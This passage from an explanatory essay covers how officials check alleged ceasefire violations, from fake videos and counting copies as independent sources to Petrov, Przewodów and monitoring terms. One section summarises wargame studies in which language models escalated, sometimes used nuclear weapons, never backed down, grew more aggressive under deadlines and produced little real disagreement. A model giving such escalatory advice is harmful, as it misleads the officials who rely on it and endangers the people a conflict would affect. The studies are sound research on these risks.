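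President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. Johnson may have wanted a reason to act anyway, so the false report was not the sole cause of the war that followed. Hanyok could not establish exactly how or why the agency's staff selected the intercepts as they did, but he thought it began with honest mistakes that people then defended.

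A modern AI system could have kept all the intercepts searchable and might have caught the changed translation, but it could also have repeated the error faster. If someone had asked it for "evidence of the attack on 4 August", it might have retrieved only the messages consistent with an attack.

### A hypothetical incident

The following case is invented. Two countries have kept a ceasefire along a river for four months. A faction that wants the war to resume fabricates a video of shells landing at night in a village on the western bank. The western country's defence minister learns of the video at 10.30 p.m. and has 90 minutes to decide what to do.

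| Time | What happens | How the error could have stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 9.40 p.m. | An anonymous account posts the video during a power cut, when nobody in the village is answering messages | A police car drives to the village |
| 9.50 p.m. | An AI system recognises the street and links the video to a real bang 9 kilometres away, where a deer has stepped on an old mine. Its summary reads: "Credible video of shelling, consistent with acoustic data" | An analyst opens the map entry and sees that the bang came from the wrong place |
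| 10.05 p.m. | Two allied services report "indications" of shelling, both drawn from the same video | The duty officer asks each ally whether it is relying on the video |
| 10.15 p.m. | The duty officer writes: "Three sources confirm shelling" | She lists where each report came from |
| 10.30 p.m. | The minister hears that an eastern artillery battery is in range but will probably move at midnight | He asks what he would lose by letting it move |
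| 10.45 p.m. | His office tells journalists that the enemy has broken the ceasefire | The office announces only that it is investigating |
| 11.10 p.m. | An eastern liaison officer denies the attack and offers a joint visit to the village. An adviser dismisses this as a lie | The minister accepts the visit, which would test the denial |
| 11.50 p.m. | The power returns and the mayor texts the interior ministry that nothing has happened | The interior ministry can reach someone with authority to cancel the strike |

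At midnight the western army destroys the battery and kills six soldiers. The eastern army shells the western bank in return, so there is now a real violation, and the next AI summary correctly reports that fighting has resumed.

Much of the harm comes from counting one source as three. Suppose the minister would have put the chance of an attack that evening at 30 per cent before seeing any reports, and that each report is three times as likely if the attack is real as if it is not. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to about 92 per cent. But all three rest on one video, so the odds should only triple, which raises the probability to about 56 per cent, and few ministers would knowingly order a strike on that chance.

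The 90-minute limit is also misleading, because it is based on how long the battery will stay in range rather than how long it takes to find out whether anyone shelled the village. The minister loses one chance to hit one battery if he waits and the attack was real, but he may lose the ceasefire if he strikes and it was fake.

### Language models as crisis advisers

The AI discussed so far only describes what happened, but a minister might also ask a language model what to do. Researchers have studied such advice mainly in simulated crises.

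*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where each model controlled eight fictional nations over 14 turns. All five escalated at times, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and their escalation was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old.

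*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and a set of language models played the same wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their overall choices were fairly similar, but the models differed from the experts in particular actions and in how much force they tended to choose. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. When the models simulated a discussion between the players, they produced very little real disagreement, which is a serious defect in a system meant to question a proposed attack.

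The choice of model can also affect the advice a government receives. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising. A ministry that switched suppliers could therefore get more aggressive advice without anyone choosing a more aggressive policy.

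For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated the opponent or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was relatively restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline, which is a concern for the minister who has 90 minutes.

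Payne's game also included accidents, in which a player's action was more severe than intended. The opponent saw only the action. These accidents are the closest any of these studies comes to a disputed ceasefire violation, though the game did not test whether a model would recognise forged evidence.

Evidence also suggests that users can change this behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to Rivera and colleagues' game, and escalation fell substantially. They argue that it is therefore too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security. The result suggests that the original findings depended partly on the setup, but it also means that a badly worded instruction could make a model more dangerous.

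These games can't show how often a real government would escalate. The models mostly acted as national leaders, whereas a model used by a government would probably advise someone who could ignore it. The models in the games also had no soldiers to lose, no colleagues threatening to resign and no way to telephone an officer across the border. A model may also respond as if the game were fiction, where crises tend to end dramatically. The games are more useful for comparing models, or for checking how one model's advice changes when a deadline or an instruction changes.

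### Whether AI calms a crisis or makes it worse

A strong argument for better sensing is that it can disprove false claims. In the invented incident, a radar that tracked shells in flight would have recorded none near the village. If AI had searched the radar data in two minutes, the minister could have learned this before his office spoke to journalists. A monitoring mission that shared the result with both sides might also have protected the eastern government from a false accusation.

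Governments at war sometimes ask for satellite evidence. After the exchange of fire on 7 December, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked the United States and Malaysia to use satellite images to establish who had fired first (The Nation, *Hun Manet urges Anwar and Trump to help halt border clashes*, 2025). Thailand's foreign minister welcomed the idea, provided the inquiry also covered landmines (The Nation, *Sihasak ‘disappointed’ with US leader, insists Thai troops hit by mines*, 2025). Each government may have expected the images to support its account, or may only have wanted to look cooperative. The satellites could easily have missed the first shot.

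Slow responses are also risky. Charap and colleagues think the lack of penalties for violations undermined the Minsk agreements. An army could exploit a slow process by moving its positions forward a few hundred metres each week while a commission argued about the previous week's move. By the time the commission reached a finding, the army would have built trenches on the new line. The victim would benefit from fast, credible attribution in this case, because always waiting for certainty would help the violator.

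People who fear escalation may object to how governments are likely to use the speed of AI assessments. If an assessment arrives in two minutes, a minister can use the time saved to check it or to strike sooner. He may feel pressure to strike sooner if he believes the enemy's software is equally fast.

It seems reasonable for a government to require more confidence for responses that are harder to reverse. It can call the other side, send a protest or move its own soldiers into shelters on weak evidence, because it can apologise or bring the soldiers back out if it was wrong. Sheltering soldiers also reduces the fear of being hit first, which is one of the main reasons for hurrying. A strike on another country's troops needs much stronger evidence. Soldiers under fire are an exception because they cannot wait for an inquiry, but they also have much better evidence than an anonymous video.

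## How people cross-check a claim before a response

An official who reads about a shelling 200 kilometres away can usually take an hour to check whether it happened. The table lists the main steps in order, with rough times for a prepared team that has working phones.

| Step | Rough time | Does it fit into an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the first post and the original file | 10 to 30 minutes for the post; hours or days for the file | Partly |
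| 2. Work out the place and time from the content | 15 minutes to several hours | Often |
| 3. Ask which other sensors should have recorded the event, and whether they did | 5 to 20 minutes | Yes, if staff can search the data |
| 4. Separate independent sources from copies | 10 to 20 minutes | Usually |
| 5. Put the claim to the other side | 5 to 30 minutes by hotline; days through a joint commission | By hotline only |
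| 6. Send a drone or a joint team | 15 minutes to 2 hours for a drone; hours or days for a team | Sometimes, for a drone |
| 7. Have someone argue the opposite case | 10 minutes | Yes |
| 8. State the confidence and what would change it | 5 minutes | Yes |

The slow steps should start first, even though they come later in the list. A drone can fly to the village while an analyst looks for the first post, and someone can make the hotline call as soon as they know the place and time of the alleged attack.

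### The clip

To find earlier copies of a video, an analyst runs several still frames from it through an image search. If a clip said to show tonight's shelling was already online last March, it must show something else. Finding no earlier copy proves much less, because a forger may have just made the clip or used footage that nobody had posted before.

The analyst then asks whoever first posted the clip for the original file, which may hold detail and metadata that the public copies have lost. A real witness can often supply a second clip from the same window or describe what is behind the camera, while a forger would have to invent more material that fits the first clip. But some witnesses don't reply because they are asleep, have no signal or are afraid, so silence is weak evidence of a fake.

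The analyst finds the place by comparing fixed features, such as a church tower, a bend in the road or a row of pylons, with maps and older pictures. By day, the direction of the shadows gives an approximate time. At night there are fewer clues, though the weather and the lights can help. In the invented attack on the river village, there was a power cut, so a lit street lamp in the video would have contradicted the story if the shells supposedly fell after the cut began.

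An analyst can also check a video's sound against its picture. The bang from a shell landing two kilometres from the camera should arrive about six seconds after the flash. If they arrive together, someone may have added the sound later, or the explosion may be closer than it looks. A careful forger can get the delay right, so a correct delay doesn't prove that the video is genuine.

These checks do not show that everything in the picture was really there. The Russian flag videos, for example, showed the right villages but with a soldier added. Detectors and signed records can supplement the checks, but they have the limits already described.

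### What else should have recorded it

Before looking at the sensor data, the analyst should write down what a real attack would have left behind. Otherwise the analyst may search only for signals that match the claim. If several shells had landed in a village, nearby microphones should have picked up the explosions, a radar that tracks shells might have detected them in flight, and a camera might have caught the flashes. People should also have called the fire brigade, arrived at the clinic and sent messages about the attack to their neighbours. These civilian traces are particularly useful because they don't depend on any army's sensors.

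Radio traffic may also help people check a claim. An artillery battery preparing to fire may exchange more messages than usual, though a disciplined one may stay off the radio. The UN's mission in Mali monitored radio transmissions and used radars, tethered balloons and drones, according to ZIF, a German centre for peace operations.

The absence of a signal is informative only where a working sensor would probably have detected one. At present, an area may show no signals because it has no microphones. Kemp describes a network of seismic and acoustic sensors that could provide basic coverage of the whole conflict zone in Ukraine, including places that other equipment does not cover. If it worked, monitors could learn something from the absence of signals almost anywhere along the front.

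### The arithmetic of sources

In another version of the invented shelling example, the minister is more sceptical and the reports are more persuasive. Before he reads anything, he puts the chance of an attack that evening at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each report is five times as likely to reach him if the attack happened as if it did not. An acoustic array near the village detects 80 per cent of such attacks and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of evenings without one.

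| What the minister has | Odds of a real attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.25 | 20% |
| One report | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 56% |
| Three independent reports | 0.25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 31.25 | 97% |
| Three copies of one clip | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 56% |
| One clip, and the array is silent | 1.25 × (0.2 ÷ 0.9) = 0.28 | 22% |
| One clip, and the array gives an alert | 1.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 10 | 91% |

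As before, three copies of a clip count only once. The array's silence then brings the minister's estimate of the probability of an attack almost back to its starting value. The array would stay silent in 20 per cent of real attacks and on 90 per cent of evenings without one, so silence is 4.5 times as likely if there was no attack.

This assumes that the array was working. If there is an even chance that someone had jammed it or cut its power, whether or not there was an attack, silence is 60 per cent likely after an attack and 95 per cent likely without one. The probability of an attack then falls only from 56 to 44 per cent. A two-minute call to the technician who runs the array may therefore be more useful than another hour spent on the video.

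Nobody knows exactly how much more likely a report is after a real attack than without one, but the minister can try different figures to see how much the result changes. If one report is twice as likely after a real attack, the probability that the attack happened, given a silent, working array, is 10 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, the probability is 36 per cent, so in both cases the attack probably did not happen.

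To find out whether two reports are independent, an official can ask whether the second would still exist if the first were false. For example, the official can ask an ally whether its report depends on a Telegram clip, and the ally can answer yes or no without naming its source. If the ally refuses to answer, the safest assumption is that its report adds little.

Reports can also share a mistake without being copies of each other. Two villagers who heard an old mine explode may honestly and separately report shelling. Their accounts are good evidence of an explosion, but both could be wrong about the cause for the same reason.

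### Asking the other side and going to look

A call to the other side works best before anyone makes a public accusation, because neither government has a position to defend yet. The caller should ask about something specific, such as whether any unit fired near a named bridge between 9.30 and 9.45 p.m., because asking "Why did you break the ceasefire?" is likely to get little more than a denial. The caller should also avoid revealing everything the sensors recorded, since a guilty commander could fit his answer to it.

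A government that violated a ceasefire may lie about it, but investigators can check a specific lie. If the accused government says that a munition exploded in a rubbish fire, there should be a burnt patch and perhaps injured soldiers in a hospital, and it can offer to show investigators both.

Inspecting the site takes longer, but it can settle whether a village has new craters. Kemp suggests that patrols carry small quadcopters with a range of about 5 kilometres and launch them from their vehicles. A quadcopter flying at 40 kilometres an hour could cover that distance in less than eight minutes. Medium-range drones suit remote areas because they can fly 150 to 200 kilometres and stay up for as long as six hours. However, a drone that has to cross most of that distance may not arrive within the hour. Either kind may alarm soldiers who have just heard about an attack, so the duty officer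 should announce the flight over the hotline first.

A team on the ground can collect fragments, measure a crater and talk to people. Kemp mentions a "three-in-a-jeep" model, which presumably puts a representative of each side in a vehicle with a third-party monitor. If all three see the same undamaged street, neither army can easily accuse the others of hiding damage. But the team may need daylight and a safe route through mines, so a government can't count on having its findings in time for a decision that night.

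### Arguing the opposite case

By this stage the staff may have spent an hour on one explanation. Someone who has seen the same evidence should then argue for other explanations, for example that the clip is fake, that it is real but old, that the explosion was an accident, or that a third party fired. For each one, that person should identify something quick to check that would be true if the explanation were right.

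If the office is inclined to dismiss the claim, someone should make the best case that the attack happened and that the odd-looking video is genuine. Officials can also wrongly reject real evidence, such as the photograph of the graves in Minab.

Appointing a critic can easily become a formality. Colleagues may ignore a critic who they know doesn't believe the argument, or feel that they have considered the alternatives because someone listed them. The critic would probably be more effective with the power to delay the briefing until staff have made one specific check. A language model can help list alternative explanations, but it will produce an argument for whichever one the user requests, so a persuasive answer is not evidence that the explanation is true.

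The final assessment should give the confidence for each claim and say what could change it, so that a minister knows what he would gain by waiting. For the invented shelling, it might read: "We put the chance that shells hit the village at about 20 per cent. The only evidence is one anonymous clip. The acoustic array was working and recorded nothing nearby. Police should arrive at 11.15 p.m., and an undamaged street would rule out the shelling."

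If the police do find craters, the staff should give separate figures for who fired and whether anyone ordered it.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow that received the signals. The system marked the warning as highly reliable. US-Soviet relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

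Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

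The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from the United States would have needed some minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. It became much stronger as time passed. Petrov therefore had to judge before the best check was available, and in later interviews he admitted that he had not been certain and put the odds at about even.

Petrov's role is easy to overstate. Much of the detailed account comes from him, and he could not have launched missiles himself. His superiors might also have rejected the warning, though that would have been harder if he had endorsed it. He added information that the computer lacked about what an attack would probably look like and how far to trust a new system.

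Petrov's reasoning about numbers does not carry over well to ceasefires. He doubted the alarm partly because five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war, but many real ceasefire violations consist of a single shell. An official who dismissed every small incident because a serious enemy would attack on a larger scale would miss most real violations. Petrov's doubts about the untested system and his attention to a second type of sensor are better guides.

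### Przewodów, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing a single anonymous US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Poland is a NATO member, so if Russia had attacked it, the other members might have had to help defend it.

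Poland held an emergency security meeting, put some military units on higher readiness and summoned the Russian ambassador. Its foreign ministry carefully described the missile as Russian-made, but a hurried reader could easily take that to mean Russia had fired it. Ukraine also used Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence missiles, so the make alone could not show who had launched this one.

Within about half a day, President Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. On 16 November, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. The Associated Press withdrew its report. President Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then became less definite.

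The first story was wrong even though nobody had fabricated evidence. The explosion, the deaths and the Russian attack across the border were real, and only the attribution was mistaken. The wreckage and the flight path showed the mistake, and they were independent evidence because an error in one would not have caused an error in the other. Zelensky's denial shows that a friendly government can be wrong about its own weapons, perhaps sincerely, since its commanders may not yet know where every missile went.

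Poland's early responses, raising the readiness of some units and summoning the ambassador, were also easy to reverse. But checking was unusually easy in this case. The missile fell on Polish soil, so Polish investigators could reach the wreckage within hours, and NATO was watching the airspace closely because of the war. A joint commission investigating a shell in a mined buffer zone would probably have neither advantage.

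### What a human reviewer can add

Governments often reassure critics that there is "a human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it. Whether this helps depends on what the reviewer can see. If an AI system describes 100 real attacks and 100 fakes with the same sentence, "Credible video of shelling, consistent with acoustic data", even an intelligent, well-trained reviewer who sees only that sentence cannot tell which attacks are real.

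A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary can still catch one that contradicts itself or places a village in the wrong country, but will miss a competent forgery because its summary will be plausible. A second reviewer who reads the same summary adds almost nothing, because, like a second copy of a clip, the second reading isn't independent evidence.

The reviewer needs the original clip, a list of the sources for each claim and access to at least one sensor that the AI did not use. A phone, enough time and the authority to stop the assessment are just as important. Stanislav Petrov had much of this in 1983, when he judged a Soviet warning of a US missile attack to be false. The reviewer should also record a first judgement of the clip before reading the AI's conclusion, because it is harder to form an independent view afterwards.

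One person doing the first four steps in the table in turn needs at least 40 minutes per claim, so a reviewer can complete them for at most 12 claims in an eight-hour shift. The OSCE mission recorded far more than that on a busy day, so someone has to decide which incidents get a careful review.

A government can test whether its reviewers catch fabricated evidence by mixing known fakes into a training exercise. One group would see only the AI summaries, and another would also see the clips and the list of sources. If both groups approved the same share of fakes, the extra material would not be helping reviewers detect them, perhaps because nobody had time to open it. The exercise would have to run on a separate system so that no test video could reach a real briefing.

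### When satellite companies withhold images

Before the 2026 war with Iran, a newspaper or a small monitoring mission could often check a claim about a damaged base by buying a recent satellite picture. That became much harder when Planet Labs lengthened its delay in releasing images to two weeks and Vantor withheld some entirely.

The earlier four-day delay was already too long for a decision needed within an hour, so extending it to two weeks made little difference to the first response. The extension mattered more afterwards, when a government was defending a public accusation or a commission was trying to establish what had happened. During those two weeks, outsiders had to rely more heavily on governments that had their own satellites and were often parties to the dispute. A forger who knew about the delay could also post a false picture immediately and expect the best rebuttal to take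 two weeks.

The restrictions were not unreasonable, because recent pictures of a base can show an attacker what the last strike missed and so endanger the soldiers there. But delaying the pictures can also make it harder to disprove a false claim about those soldiers.

Some alternatives remained. Archived pictures are useful because a forger may have started from one. The unchanged vehicles in the altered picture of the base in Bahrain suggested that it was made this way. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of most places every few days, but each pixel is 10 metres across, so a large burn mark may be visible while a howitzer would be at most a smudge. Other satellites detect heat from large fires, and the results are published within hours, but a single shell landing in a wet field would probably go undetected.

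Access to satellite images can also depend on politics. In March 2025, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American programme, including those from Maxar (now Vantor). A monitoring mission that relies on one country's companies could lose access to images during the kind of crisis it was set up to calm.

The parties could reduce this risk by arranging access in advance with suppliers in at least two countries. The contracts could cover only a narrow buffer zone and exclude bases elsewhere, which would answer much of the security objection. A supplier's government might still order the supplier to stop providing access, so a mission would need other ways to check claims.

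### When monitoring provokes violations

More sensors would help with many of these checks, but they can also cause new incidents. *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (Sticher and Verjee, 2023) observes that little is known about when and how satellites, drones and cameras improve compliance with a ceasefire, and that scholars disagree about their overall effect.

*The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025) examines monitoring in Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine, using archives, documents and more than 100 interviews. Verjee accepts that ceasefires with third-party monitors generally last longer. But he finds that monitoring can provoke the parties as well as restrain them, because it gives them new ways to send signals and something new to resist.

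Monitoring equipment creates a kind of violation that a commander may consider low-risk, because shooting out a camera is less likely to cause an international crisis than shooting at a monitor, which could kill someone. Kemp, drawing on Verjee's work, adds that an army may attack the equipment to find out what the monitors can see and how they will react. He also cites Sticher and Verjee's idea of "signaling violations", in which a party may break the truce partly because monitors are there to notice.

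Hiding weapons from the monitors may also help a party militarily, because soldiers who learn to hide a howitzer from the monitors' drones also learn to hide it from the enemy's. If both parties can see the monitors' live pictures, each may learn where the other's guns are.

Verjee's interviews and documents are good evidence that these things happen, but they are less suited to showing how often they happen or whether a particular mission would have seen fewer violations without its drones. The link between monitoring and longer ceasefires is also hard to interpret, because parties that are serious about peace may be more willing to accept monitors, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is.

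A broken camera has several possible explanations. An attacker may have disabled it before moving troops, a bored sentry may have shot it for target practice, or an officer may have broken it to see how long the repair would take. The analyst should check whether anything else happened nearby at the same time before treating the loss as the start of an offensive.

Kemp recommends that the agreement count an attack on monitoring equipment as a violation. This seems right, since otherwise a party could disable the monitoring without breaking any term. But it would also raise the number of violations, and officials who watch only the total might think the ceasefire was collapsing when the increase came from repeated shooting at a monitoring mast. Counting attacks on equipment separately would help.

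### Ceasefire terms that make checking possible

Many of these checks depend on access, which a government can't easily negotiate in the hour after an alleged attack. The parties would do better to agree on access while writing the ceasefire. Kemp thinks ambiguity may help the parties reach a political settlement but is dangerous in the technical parts of a ceasefire.

The agreement should first define a violation in a way that an investigator can test. For example, investigators can use a photograph, a map and a ruler to check a ban on weapons larger than 12.7 mm within 15 kilometres of the line, whereas a ban on "hostile activity" leaves both sides arguing about motives. The definition should also state which incidents trigger an inquiry.

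Both parties need access to the same raw data. If the coordination centre that Kemp proposes supplied only AI summaries, a party could not find the mistake in one and would have an excuse to reject them all. Armies will be reluctant to share data from their own best sensors because it could reveal how those sensors work. A workable compromise might be to share all data from the mission's equipment and require a party to provide its own recordings only when it relies on them in a complaint.

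Live access creates the military problem described above. The centre could instead release recordings from a short period around an alleged incident, say 15 minutes either side, as soon as one party complains. That would give investigators what they need within the hour without giving each army a permanent view of the other. A party might then file false complaints to obtain recordings, so the centre would have to watch for this.

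Custody records should cover devices and debris as well as files, and should give the time of each handover. If an agreement had required Thai officers to seal the Cambodian soldier's phone and let a neutral examiner copy it, Cambodia would have found it harder to dismiss the images of mine-laying. Crater fragments need the same care, because someone could move a piece of an old mortar bomb to a new crater.

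Ceasefire agreements should include terms specific to drones. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, offers mediators, negotiators and monitors options for dealing with the problems that drones create in a ceasefire. One basic problem is that people on the ground often can't tell whose drone they are looking at.

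Kemp suggests several ways to identify the monitors' drones. They could have a distinctive colour, flashing lights or a recognisable sound, and carry a transponder. Each authorised drone could also send a rapidly changing digital signature that the parties can check against a shared register. A drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm. Radio receivers along the edge of the zone could scan for unauthorised control signals, and monitors could log each signal with the radar track and video from the same moment.

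These measures work better for recognising authorised drones than for identifying who sent the others. An alarm shows that an unregistered drone is in the zone, but either army, an armed group or a civilian could have launched it. Some drones receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable, so they may send no radio signal for the receivers to detect. A neutral-looking drone could also be a fake, so checking its signature matters more than checking its colours.

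Finally, a joint inquiry needs deadlines, so that a party can't delay until the evidence has gone. Kemp calls for agreed procedures to investigate serious violations but does not suggest time limits. The following schedule is only an illustration:

- **Within 15 minutes:** the duty officers speak, and the centre preserves all recordings of the place and time.
- **Within 2 hours:** a drone with a valid signature flies over the site, weather permitting.
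- **Within 24 hours:** a joint team visits the site in daylight.
- **Within 72 hours:** the team publishes what it agrees on and what it does not.

The last deadline should not require a unanimous finding. Separate accounts with the same raw data attached would be more useful than no account at all, because outsiders could at least compare them. The parties could also agree not to assign blame publicly until after the drone flight, so that a minister would not have to accuse anyone before seeing the site.

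A party that carried out an attack has good reason to miss every deadline, but some of its excuses may be true, such as that the road is mined. The agreement could therefore require it to propose another route or allow a second drone flight, and treat an unexplained refusal as a separate violation. Kemp would put the joint mechanism under an organisation such as the UN or the OSCE, which could then take a serious refusal to the governments concerned. The party could still keep the road closed, but doing so would harm it politically even if nobody ever established who fired.
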